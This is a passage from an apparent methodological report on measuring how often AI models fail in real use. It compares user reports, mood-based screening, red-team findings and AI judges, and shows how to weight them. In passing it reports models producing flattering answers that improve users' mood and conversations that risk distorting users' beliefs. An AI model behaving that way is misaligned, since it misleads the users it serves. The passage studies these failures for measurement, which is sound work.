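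This approach needs reviewers who can recognise what the user missed, but sometimes the user knows more than the reviewers do. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms and got one that deleted whole rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and complained.

The developer also has to draw the sample before the conversations are deleted. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 and found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them. To measure the trend over the preceding year, they had to use rated conversations, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited period.

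OpenAI's sentiment study draws on users' reactions without waiting for them to report a problem. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood worsens, then assess whether ChatGPT did anything wrong. Users had described some of the problems the judges found, but others seemed imperceptible to users.

As the first section mentioned, conversations in which the user's mood worsens are only about twice as likely as others to contain violations. If mood worsens in 5% of the running example's transcripts, those 50,000 should contain about 95 of the 1,000 failures, leaving about 905 in the rest. The factor of two may be somewhat too high, since a judge that reads an angry reply may be more likely to find fault with the answer before it. Searching for worsening mood would also tend to miss flattering failures, which probably improve the user's mood.

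The developer can compute mood for every conversation it is allowed to analyse, which is a great advantage over user reports. It can then review conversations with and without worsening mood at chosen rates and weight them as in any selection by features. Sheahan uses mood to find and describe problems, which doesn't require weights, but estimating a failure rate would.

### Red-team findings

Red-team findings differ from user reports because the testers set out to make the model fail and choose the inputs themselves. Their findings therefore depend on their methods, patience and what they expect to go wrong.

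A confirmed finding proves that a failure is possible, which is enough to refute a claim that the model never does something, but it doesn't show how often the failure happens. If an attack works once in 200 tries on average, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once, and the finding may look the same as one from an attack that works every time. If a long search finds no failures, the rule of three can't be used to bound the failure rate, because the attempts weren't a random sample of what users do.

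Weighting doesn't solve this. An elaborate attack that no user sends has a covariate weight of zero, so it contributes nothing to the estimated failure rate, and an ordinary request that no tester tried isn't in the data to be weighted.

A developer can estimate the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate from testing by a count of requests of the same kind in traffic. Suppose one kind of request makes the model fail half the time, and a search of the million transcripts finds 20 such requests. The expected number of failures of this kind is 10. Counting requests takes much less work than judging answers, so this can work even for very rare failures. The estimate assumes that real requests fail as often as the testers' versions, which is doubtful if the testers polished the wording until it worked. The count can also quickly become outdated if somebody publishes the attack.

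To compare AI judges, Sheahan built a test set from production conversations and red-team exercises, with problem cases deliberately more common than in production. More capable judges had higher F1 scores on it. The set is well suited to that comparison, but the scores depend on the mix of cases. A judge with the running example's 80% recall and 1% false-positive rate would have an F1 of 88% on a set in which half the cases are failures, and 14% on the actual traffic. If the developer recorded how much it oversampled the production cases, it can weight them back to their true share. For a deployment estimate, it has to leave out the red-team cases.

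Red-team queries can be removed only if somebody marked them. Unell and colleagues found 11 among 889 rated interactions, and could remove them because the testers had typed an agreed comment into the feedback box. Without that comment, the testers would have appeared as clinicians in the hospital's data.
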